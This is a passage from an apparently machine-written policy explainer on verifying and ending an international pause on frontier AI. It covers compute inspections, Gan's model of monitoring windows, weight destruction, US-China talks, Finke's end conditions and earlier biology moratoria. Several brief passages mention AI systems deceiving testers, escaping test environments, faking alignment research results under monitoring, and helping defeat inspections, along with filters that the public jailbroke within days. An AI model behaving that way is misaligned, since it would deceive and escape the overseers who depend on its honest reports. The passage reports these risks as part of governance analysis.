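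These techniques address the worry, familiar from arms control, that inspections reveal too much. But they don't cover undeclared chips, and a proof is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to avoid relying on the chips by attaching monitoring devices to the network cables.

### Why secret research is harder to see

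A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips, a great deal of electricity and a building that satellites can photograph, but developing a better training method may take only a few researchers and a small cluster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If this progress continued in secret for three years, the 1,000 hidden chips in the first table could train a model equal to today's frontier in about seven weeks instead of four years.

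Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A single discovery might come without the warning that steady improvement would give inspectors.

For these reasons, the draft treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, while allowing work on applications such as medical diagnosis. In medium-sized training runs, developers could use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method there would be evidence of banned research, but a careful violator would avoid using its discoveries in runs that inspectors monitored.

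Inspectors would mostly have to monitor people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a government could train new researchers unknown to foreign inspectors.

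Whistleblowers might be the best source on secret research, because they understand what they have seen. The draft treaty would offer them asylum and money. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' science advisers, also recommends protecting them, and warns that companies' own reports can't replace outside checks. Whistleblowing works less well where the state can punish a person's family, so it might expose violations more reliably in some countries than in others.

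A ban on research also makes it harder to stay ready to resume development, because the experiments that best keep engineers in practice are the most likely to produce improvements the ban forbids.

### How long would inspectors have?

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how quickly inspectors would have to find a violation. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. The follower's catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader paused.

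The follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. The second source dries up as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to learn. With a steady research speed a, a starting gap G and a share δ of the remaining gap closed each month by learning,

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If the follower's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap each month and learning closes 13.2% of the remaining gap, the follower catches up in 12 months. It would take six months at the initial speed, but learning slows as the gap shrinks.

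Gan's full model also assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that cheats in the second year faces the same gap as before but closes it faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years.

He then asks when both countries would still prefer to comply. He assigns each of them a value of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A cheat that is caught in time ends up in the race. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

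q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2

This is less than 2.5 if q is above 32%, so inspectors don't have to be very good to deter cheating.

If inspectors detect violations at an average rate of m per month, their chance of detecting one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the amount by which pausing beats racing. That caps m at 0.0556, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

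| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would burden the countries more than the pause benefits them.

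The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the follower could not catch up before it ended. Doubling it lengthens the window to 13.8 months, which is more than the follower needs even at the start, so the agreement is never workable.

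The two countries can also make the agreement last longer by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. When he applies the same reduction to the game, the pause becomes more valuable, cheating becomes less tempting, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

Gan wrote the paper partly to test Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Even with the monitoring cost halved, the agreement in his example lasts only slightly more than half of that five-year pause. A pause of less than 12 months barely needs monitoring in this model, because the follower could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart even if nobody noticed the cheating.

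### A slow restart uses up the time

In Gan's model, a country that finds a violation responds by restarting its own development. The response window is therefore the time the violator needs to catch up minus the time the responding country needs to restart. If the follower needs nine months to catch up and the leader needs two to restart, inspectors have seven months to find the violation.

The dates above assume that the leader can restart immediately. Gan also calculated the effect of a delay of one or two months, and his formula gives the last row:

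| Leader's restart time | Agreement lasts until | With half the monitoring cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
| 1 month | Month 14.8 | Month 30.6 |
| 2 months | Month 10.9 | Month 25.4 |
| Slightly over 5.1 months | Never workable | About month 12 |

At the normal monitoring cost, two months of restart time shorten the agreement by eight months. A promise like the American one to stay ready to resume nuclear testing within two to three years would be useless here.

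Readiness to restart would probably decline gradually as people left and software aged. Suppose the leader could restart immediately on the first day of the pause, but each month added three days to its restart time. The agreement would then fail at about month 13 instead of month 18.9, even though the leader could still restart in about six weeks. A government that let its readiness decline to save money could therefore undermine the pause long before anyone needed to restart.

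If both sides lose readiness at the same rate, the effects largely cancel out, because the follower also needs longer to start cheating. But a follower that plans to cheat can secretly keep its engineers in practice, while a leader that trusts the agreement may not bother, so the decline would hurt the honest party most. Supervised practice for both sides, like the monthly machine runs that inspectors allowed at Yongbyon, would reduce this danger.

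### How far can the example be trusted?

Gan stresses that his dates illustrate the model and don't forecast how long a treaty would last. He had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and control, and he took several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He varied many of the assumptions to see how far the date would move. His more general result, that growing compute shortens the time to respond, is much more robust than the specific date of month 18.9.

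| Changed assumption | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| AI takes twice as long to reach top-expert level | Month 19.1 |
| The leader would control 55% of the outcome of a race, not 50% | Month 10.8 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as compute grows | Month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never workable |

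The last row matters most for two powers of similar strength. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, even from six months behind. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the rivals were also equally capable, either could move ahead on the first day of cheating. An agreement would then be possible only if cheating took a long time to become decisive.

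He also treats being overtaken as the decisive loss. In his simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full 36 months after the follower cheats is overtaken but still reaches top-expert AI first. The follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating if only that milestone mattered, but it would gain a great deal if it could use its temporary lead, for example to attack its rival's computers.

The threat to restart may not be credible either. When Gan used the catastrophe risks from the scenario behind his model, racing carried an 80% chance of disaster, so the leader preferred to keep waiting even after discovering cheating. The threat became credible only at month 6.1, once safety research had made a race less dangerous, and the agreement failed at month 10.4. When he used much lower risks, the threat was credible from the start, but the pause was worth so little that the agreement lasted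 only a few days.

A bigger problem for governments that fear catastrophe is that Gan's standard only requires enough monitoring to deter cheating. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10%, the countries would have to monitor six times as intensively from the first day. By his formula, this would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating.

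The model leaves out repeated renewals, which could give both sides more reason to comply, and better technology, which could make monitoring cheaper over time. These omissions make it too pessimistic. It also leaves out false alarms by inspectors and the risk that inspections expose military secrets, which makes it too optimistic.

The countries could also keep the catch-up time from shrinking by limiting compute so that neither side's research capacity grew. The draft treaty would let the United States and China cap the yearly production of AI chips to prevent a stockpile that one of them could use after withdrawing. The cap would allow for replacing old chips, so it need not destroy the ability to resume. However, chip factories would have less work and might lose some of their capacity to expand.

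### Destroying weights to gain time

A proposal that circulated shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 would set the limit of a pause by breakout time, as the Iran deal did. The parties would choose a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous abilities, rather than freezing AI at its current level. Those abilities include AI that can improve itself without human help and AI that can help someone release a new virus. The margin is wide because AI speeds up AI research, which makes the breakout time hard to estimate. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, the other parties would still have eight months to a year.

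The proposal assumes that self-improving AI may be only one to two years away, so the permitted level would have to be lower than today's frontier. The parties would therefore destroy the weights of some existing models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. They could order more weights destroyed later if someone leaked a better training method. Tighter chip limits could partly achieve the same effect, since a developer with half the chips needs longer to reach the same point.

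Destroying weights removes the part of a paused programme that is easiest to preserve. It would also conflict with Anthropic's promise to preserve its publicly released models. A developer that still had its code, data, chips and staff could train a similar model, perhaps within months, because it would know that the method works. To guarantee a delay of two to three years, the parties might also have to destroy records or dismantle chips, and each further step would slow an authorised resumption.

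Scher and colleagues considered an extreme option in which governments would decommission AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected the idea because they think governments can monitor chips well enough to keep the benefits of the chips.

A long breakout time could allow the parties to maintain less readiness to restart. If cheating took 24 months to become decisive and the critical window were still 6.89 months, the responding country could take up to 17 months to restart.

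No test can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of its model's weights, although a digital fingerprint can prove that it still has them. If a pause required deletion, an honest developer would lose its model, while a dishonest one could hide a copy on a few hard drives and restart with a large advantage. Locking the declared copies away under joint control would be safer. This wouldn't reveal a hidden copy either, but the honest party could recover its model if the other side cheated.

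### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China began to discuss AI safety formally in 2026 but have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that China announced a new AI dialogue as an official result of the Beijing summit in May, while Washington initially issued no matching statement. In July, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel".

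In September the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI safety, and Washington proposed that they notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents were still under discussion in late November, when an event announced in Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covered them.

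Neither the US nor the Chinese government could yet reliably supply the information that an AI safety channel between them needs. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it has divided oversight among several agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* adds that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

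The American and Chinese governments recognise some of the same dangers. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, said that official Chinese guidance now names AI that improves itself, deceives its testers or escapes from test environments. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public. But neither those rules nor American law gives an independent evaluator a permanent place inside a laboratory, which Amodei has proposed. Under an agreement, each country would have to accept at home much of what it demanded of the other.

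Even companies in the same country find mutual checks difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models, which would have been far less intrusive than a treaty inspection. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use the US-China dialogue to start preparing verification measures, so that they are ready if leaders later want an agreement. This seems sensible because a method that takes five years to develop would not be ready if a government wanted a pause next spring.

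### The case that verification is out of reach

The sceptics' best technical argument is that if a pause lets companies keep serving customers, it is hard to verify that the chips left running aren't also being used for training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes three demanding ways to check. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute answers so thoroughly that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could carry hidden messages. The essay argues that at least one of these would be necessary for confidence that the checks were slowing training substantially, and it reports no known prototype that had achieved any of them.

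One of the draft treaty's assumptions has also become weaker since it was written. Scher and colleagues wrote that verifying that nobody is training a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this difficulty was tolerable, because the models of the time didn't seem able to contribute much to such research. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Inspectors who allowed data centres to run such models would have to check what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues warned that this might become impossible.

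More capable AI could also help a government defeat the inspections. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current methods would withstand a superintelligent opponent. This is a reason to pause before such a system exists, but it also means that inspectors might have to trust equipment that nobody has tested against the strongest attacker.

These objections are much stronger against some pauses than against others. Governments could verify a shutdown of the largest known data centres now, though it would badly disrupt everyone who uses them. They could probably also verify a pause of several months that covered only large training runs, provided that inspectors could stay at the sites and limit the data links. No one can verify today a pause of several years that lets the same chips serve customers and also bans secret research. The Oxford report's estimate of a few years covers the data centres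 in such a pause, but finding hidden researchers would still depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

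## Who would decide that a pause is over?

Even if inspectors could verify a pause perfectly, someone would have to decide when to end it. Inspectors can report that nobody is training a large model, but they can't settle whether it is safe to resume. The parties will argue about that, because some of them would gain from an early restart. Most published plans describe the limits in detail but include only a few lines on lifting them.

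Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concentrates on how limits would be removed. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the compute that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would rise gradually, with one increase for each relaxation condition the parties met. Meeting a termination condition would end the agreement permanently.

### Four tests and seven conditions

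Finke judges conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the pause going.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition holds, from evidence that all the parties trust.
- **Sovereignty:** a state that changes its mind has a lawful way out. Without one, it is more likely to cheat.
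- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He then grades seven types of condition:

| Type | What loosens the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
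| No condition | Consent of all parties | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date, unless the parties renew | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | One state's decision to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | A period without serious harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Global project | A joint AI project under international control | Medium | High | Low | Low |
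| Preparedness | Progress in safety research and in society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | Conditions that the parties write during the pause | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Preparedness is the only type with high accuracy, but it is very hard to define. A council of experts could judge it, though the parties would first have to agree on what question to ask it. If the council had to estimate the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years, a government that worried more about unemployment, or tolerated more risk, might reject the answer.

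Narrower questions are easier to answer, but a good result can still be misleading. Finke describes an experiment on filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testers attacked the system for about 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers on every test case. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the parties to a pause had made the first result a condition for relaxing the limits, they would have relaxed them because of a defence that soon failed.

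The grades for a period without AI incidents look generous, mainly because a year without incidents from the permitted models is poor evidence about the safety of stronger ones. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents for 2025, so the parties could hardly wait for a year with none and would have to argue about a threshold. He also notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm, and that someone who opposed a restart could cause an incident on purpose.

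A global project would let its members balance speed against safety without racing one another. But it might become more powerful than any single member, so few governments would want to create it. If the agreement required a particular state to join, that state could prolong the pause by staying out.

A pause with no condition for resuming can still end. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without exit terms normally ends only when all the parties consent. A party can sometimes also cite a fundamental change of circumstances to withdraw, and Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as one. In the US, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A later Congress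 could repeal such a law, so the majority at the time would decide whether to restart.

### How treaties end

Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them includes a test that would show its purpose had been achieved and release everyone from it. They have end dates, exit clauses or both.

This is partly because most of these agreements have permanent aims. Nobody expects biological weapons to become acceptable once certain research is complete. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Finke did not survey, came closer to what a pause needs. The parties were to lift a group of sanctions after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, and when the date arrived in October 2023, European governments kept their sanctions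 because Iran had broken the deal's limits. Governments can therefore agree to a condition that combines a date with an inspector's finding, but even the fixed date did not guarantee that sanctions would be lifted once one side had stopped complying.

Arms control treaties often have a fixed term. The START treaty of 1991 was to run for 15 years, with possible five-year extensions. New START, a successor, had a ten-year term, which the United States and Russia extended by five years shortly before it ran out in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, was to continue after 1936 unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date.

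Other treaties last indefinitely but let a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice.

North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little protection a notice period can give. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal, but their objections did not keep inspectors at Yongbyon.

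### Five years to write the conditions

Because nobody can yet define adequate preparedness, Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which the parties work out a definition. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties would have to approve them. If the parties could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

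His model is the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments signed a convention that mainly committed them to research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. For AI he would reverse the order and have governments set limits from the first day, then work out the conditions for loosening them later.

This reversal also changes the incentives, which Finke doesn't discuss. Ozone damage continued while negotiators had no agreement, so delay hurt those who wanted action. Under Finke's AI proposal, the limits end if the parties fail to agree, so a government that wants to resume early only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension.

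The number of parties makes this worse. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33. If each were 95% likely to approve an extension, and they decided independently, the chance that all would approve is

0.95³³ = 0.18

Allies influence one another, so the real chance would probably be higher. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems too unlikely, a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead. Limiting the vote to the United States and China would raise the chance to 90% in this example, but the other members would then have no say in when a shared danger returns.

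### Does four months' notice make sense?

Finke would also let any party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. He chooses four months because one frontier facility was built in about that time, although the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months. This notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

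xAI probably set the four-month record with its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, which it fitted out in an existing factory in 2024. Its capacity was well below a gigawatt at the time. A newcomer without xAI's money, suppliers and power equipment would usually need longer, so the figure is cautious in that respect.

In other respects it isn't cautious enough. The members may not notice the construction immediately, and they also need time to restart. Suppose the newcomer takes b months to build, a member notices after d months and gives notice at once, and it needs r months to restart after the notice expires. To begin training no later than the newcomer, it needs a notice period of at most

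b − d − r

If a newcomer's build takes four months, and a member needs one month to detect it and two months to restart, the notice period can last at most one month. A four-month notice period works only if the member detects the build on the first day and can restart immediately. If the agreement let members prepare to restart during the notice period, the limit in this example would be three months. With a 12-month build, the notice period could last nine months even if members could not prepare early. The newcomer must also finish its training run before it has a competitive model, which gives the members some extra time.

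The notice period's second purpose is to protect the parties that stay. If China announced that it was leaving, the United States would want to be able to restart before China's limits lapsed. Four months' notice would be enough if it could restart in three months, but not if it needed a year. The parties should therefore make the notice period at least as long as the longest restart time that any of them has demonstrated in a rehearsal. If that is longer than a newcomer would need to build, no notice period can serve both purposes, and the parties would have to improve their readiness or detect new data centres earlier. Finke acknowledges that monitoring chips worldwide would change his calculation.

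### Other designs for an ending

Scher and colleagues set no date for the end of their halt. Finke lists three of their conditions for ending it: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. The council that runs the agreement could adjust the training limits, but either the United States or China could use its veto to keep them in place. The design strongly protects against a joint decision to restart too soon, but offers little reassurance to anyone who fears that the pause will never end.

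An earlier scheme for companies, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and other developers would pause related work. They would study the danger, add safeguards and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme had four versions, which relied on public pressure, contracts between developers, a shared auditor or the law, and who could declare the pause over would depend on the version. The halts of 2026 followed only the first part of this plan, because no rule required OpenAI's rivals to stop when OpenAI did.

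**Plan A.** The most detailed scenario is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI. Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues wrote it and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It has two pauses. In 2029 the United States and China stop training new models but keep using existing ones, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. They negotiate rules, then let training resume under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. The second pause comes in the mid-2030s, when they stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts.

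In the story, the second pause lasts until about 2040, but 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that it can continue indefinitely if researchers haven't learned to align more capable systems by then. The evidence for a restart would come largely from AI systems, because vast numbers of them would do the alignment research. People would have to check that these systems weren't faking the results, and Plan A relies on monitoring and secure data centres while people check.

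The scenario's designers want a planned restart partly because they expect any deal to break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives three more reasons: a country that hid 1.5% of its own chips could gain a decisive lead in a little over a decade, dangerous training will get cheaper, and a long delay leaves people exposed to pandemics and wars that safe AI might help prevent. The main alternative, Plan S, is a full stop. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the designers as thinking that even a well-run Plan S would plausibly collapse into a new race within about a decade. They still consider Plan S the better choice for anyone who thinks the deal would be stable and that more capable AI would help little with safety.

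Plan A also discourages governments from leaving the deal early. China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers there before its rival could seize them. A government that left early would therefore lose most of the compute it had gained during the deal, while an agreed restart would preserve it. This deterrent depends on the computers being destroyed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that compute might have grown ten- or a hundredfold by the time a deal broke down, so if the data centres survived, the new race would be much faster than the one the deal had interrupted. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%.

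Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using any significantly more capable model to build its successor. This would need no treaty, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Development could normally resume automatically when the time was up. But a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially, so officials would decide in difficult cases.

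A waiting period would cause only a modest delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two results agree, but they come from the same group's modelling. Both are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would bring.

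Lifland's estimate also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Under Amodei's wording it applies only to significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by dividing one large advance into several small ones. Someone would have to decide what counts as significant. Lifland thinks such disputed judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but would rather leave them to the government than to the companies. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and suspects that a determined company could game them without much difficulty.

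Lifland would prefer the United States to pause AI research first and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. This is also a condition for relaxing the pause, but the US government would have to judge China's intentions, and it would be under great pressure to assume the worst.

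### How three scientific moratoria ended

Biologists have paused research over safety fears several times, and these pauses did end.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. The moratorium covered few experiments, so laboratories could continue their other work. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The riskiest experiments remained off limits, and some others had to wait until researchers developed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in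 June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

In at least one city, the local government made the final decision, not scientists. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. It extended the moratorium while a panel of residents studied whether to allow them. The panel recommended going ahead with some additional safeguards, and the council allowed the work in February 1977.

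The second case concerned H5N1 bird flu, which is often deadly to people but rarely spreads between them. Teams in the Netherlands and the United States had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. A year later, a nearly identical group of 40 declared it over for countries that had decided on their safety rules. Researchers in the United States, or elsewhere with American funding, had to wait for the US government, which published its funding criteria the following month. Laboratories continued their other flu research during the pause.

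In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The funding pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. In December 2017 the health department introduced a special review for risky proposals, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which received exceptions before it ended. The affected scientists could still work on other projects, but a young researcher on a temporary contract could have left within those three years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

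People ended each of these pauses once they had a procedure for handling the risk, such as containment rules or a funding review. Nobody had to show that the danger had fallen below a set level. A procedure is much easier to verify than a level of danger, but it may not be accurate enough for AI, where one mistake could be irreversible.

These cases also differ in who decided to end the pause. The flu researchers ended their own, much as OpenAI did when it resumed training in October 2026. The agency that funded the gain-of-function work ended that pause, and it had less to gain from any single project than the researchers did. Cambridge gave the question to residents with no stake in the research, and they still chose to let it continue, so giving the decision to outsiders does not have to lead to a permanent ban.

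### Too long or too short

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for warning about superintelligence, also worries about never building it. In a 2013 paper he counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive without ever reaching its potential. Ten years later he told the magazine UnHerd that public alarm about AI could go too far and lead to a lasting ban. A pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Officials might demand proof of safety that nobody can supply, since they would take the blame for a disaster but not for a delayed cure. In a LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's scenario, a commenter imagined that in 2040, after a full stop to AI development, talks about how to restart safely and fairly would still be dragging on.

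The biology moratoria partly support this fear. The flu pause lasted six times as long as planned, and the Cambridge halt lasted more than twice as long as planned. The American halt to nuclear testing, which began with a nine-month law, has lasted 34 years. But all three biology pauses ended while many scientists still wanted to do the work and had laboratories for it. If an AI pause lasted until skilled people had dispersed, fewer of them would be left to demand a restart.

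A pause could also end too early. Companies would have idle data centres and impatient shareholders, and armed forces would suspect their rivals. The Soviet Union broke the first nuclear test moratorium in 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared in advance, and the United States left the Iran deal after three years. These agreements resemble an AI pause between great powers more closely than the biology moratoria do, because virologists did not expect waiting to put their countries at a military disadvantage. A pause between rivals therefore seems more likely to end too early than to become permanent. A permanent pause is more plausible in domestic law, especially in countries with no AI industry to object.

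The rules for ending a pause differ mainly in what happens if nobody can agree.

| Rule | If the parties can't agree | Fear it answers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The limits end on a set date | A permanent pause | Opponents only have to wait |
| Vote needed to continue | The limits end | A permanent pause | One veto can end the pause |
| Vote needed to lift | The limits stay | An early restart | One veto can prolong the pause |
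| Automatic restart on a condition | The limits end once the condition holds | New conditions at the last minute | The test may be outdated or easy to game |
| Stepwise increases | Only the next step waits | Both, in part | Many small steps can add up to a large one |

A renewal vote can guard against a pause ending too early or lasting too long, depending on what happens when the governments disagree. Suppose that two governments review a pause every two years, and that at each review each independently has an 80% chance of wanting to continue. If both must agree to continue, the pause survives one review 64% of the time and three in a row only 26% of the time. If both must agree to stop, it survives one review 96% of the time and three in a row 88% of the time.

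An automatic restart protects developers that have done the safety work from officials who keep adding demands. But it also prevents officials from reacting to bad news, such as a new way to defeat the safeguards. Finke's gradual increases limit the damage from a wrong decision if the parties test each new level before moving to the next.

Finke points out that known dates also let developers spend the last months preparing for a rush, if they are confident the limits will lapse. But ending the limits without warning would reward whoever had secretly prepared most. The parties could reduce both problems by announcing each increase in the limit at least as far ahead as the slowest of them needs to restart, and by keeping the first increases small.

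The default could also change over time. The limits could stay in place until an agreed date unless both leading powers consented to lift them, and lapse after that date unless both consented to keep them. This would guard against a hasty restart in the first years, when it would be most dangerous because safety research has had little time. Neither power could keep the pause going forever by itself, and either could end it early on its own only by withdrawing. An independent body could report on the safety conditions throughout, so that a government that ignored its findings would have to do so openly.
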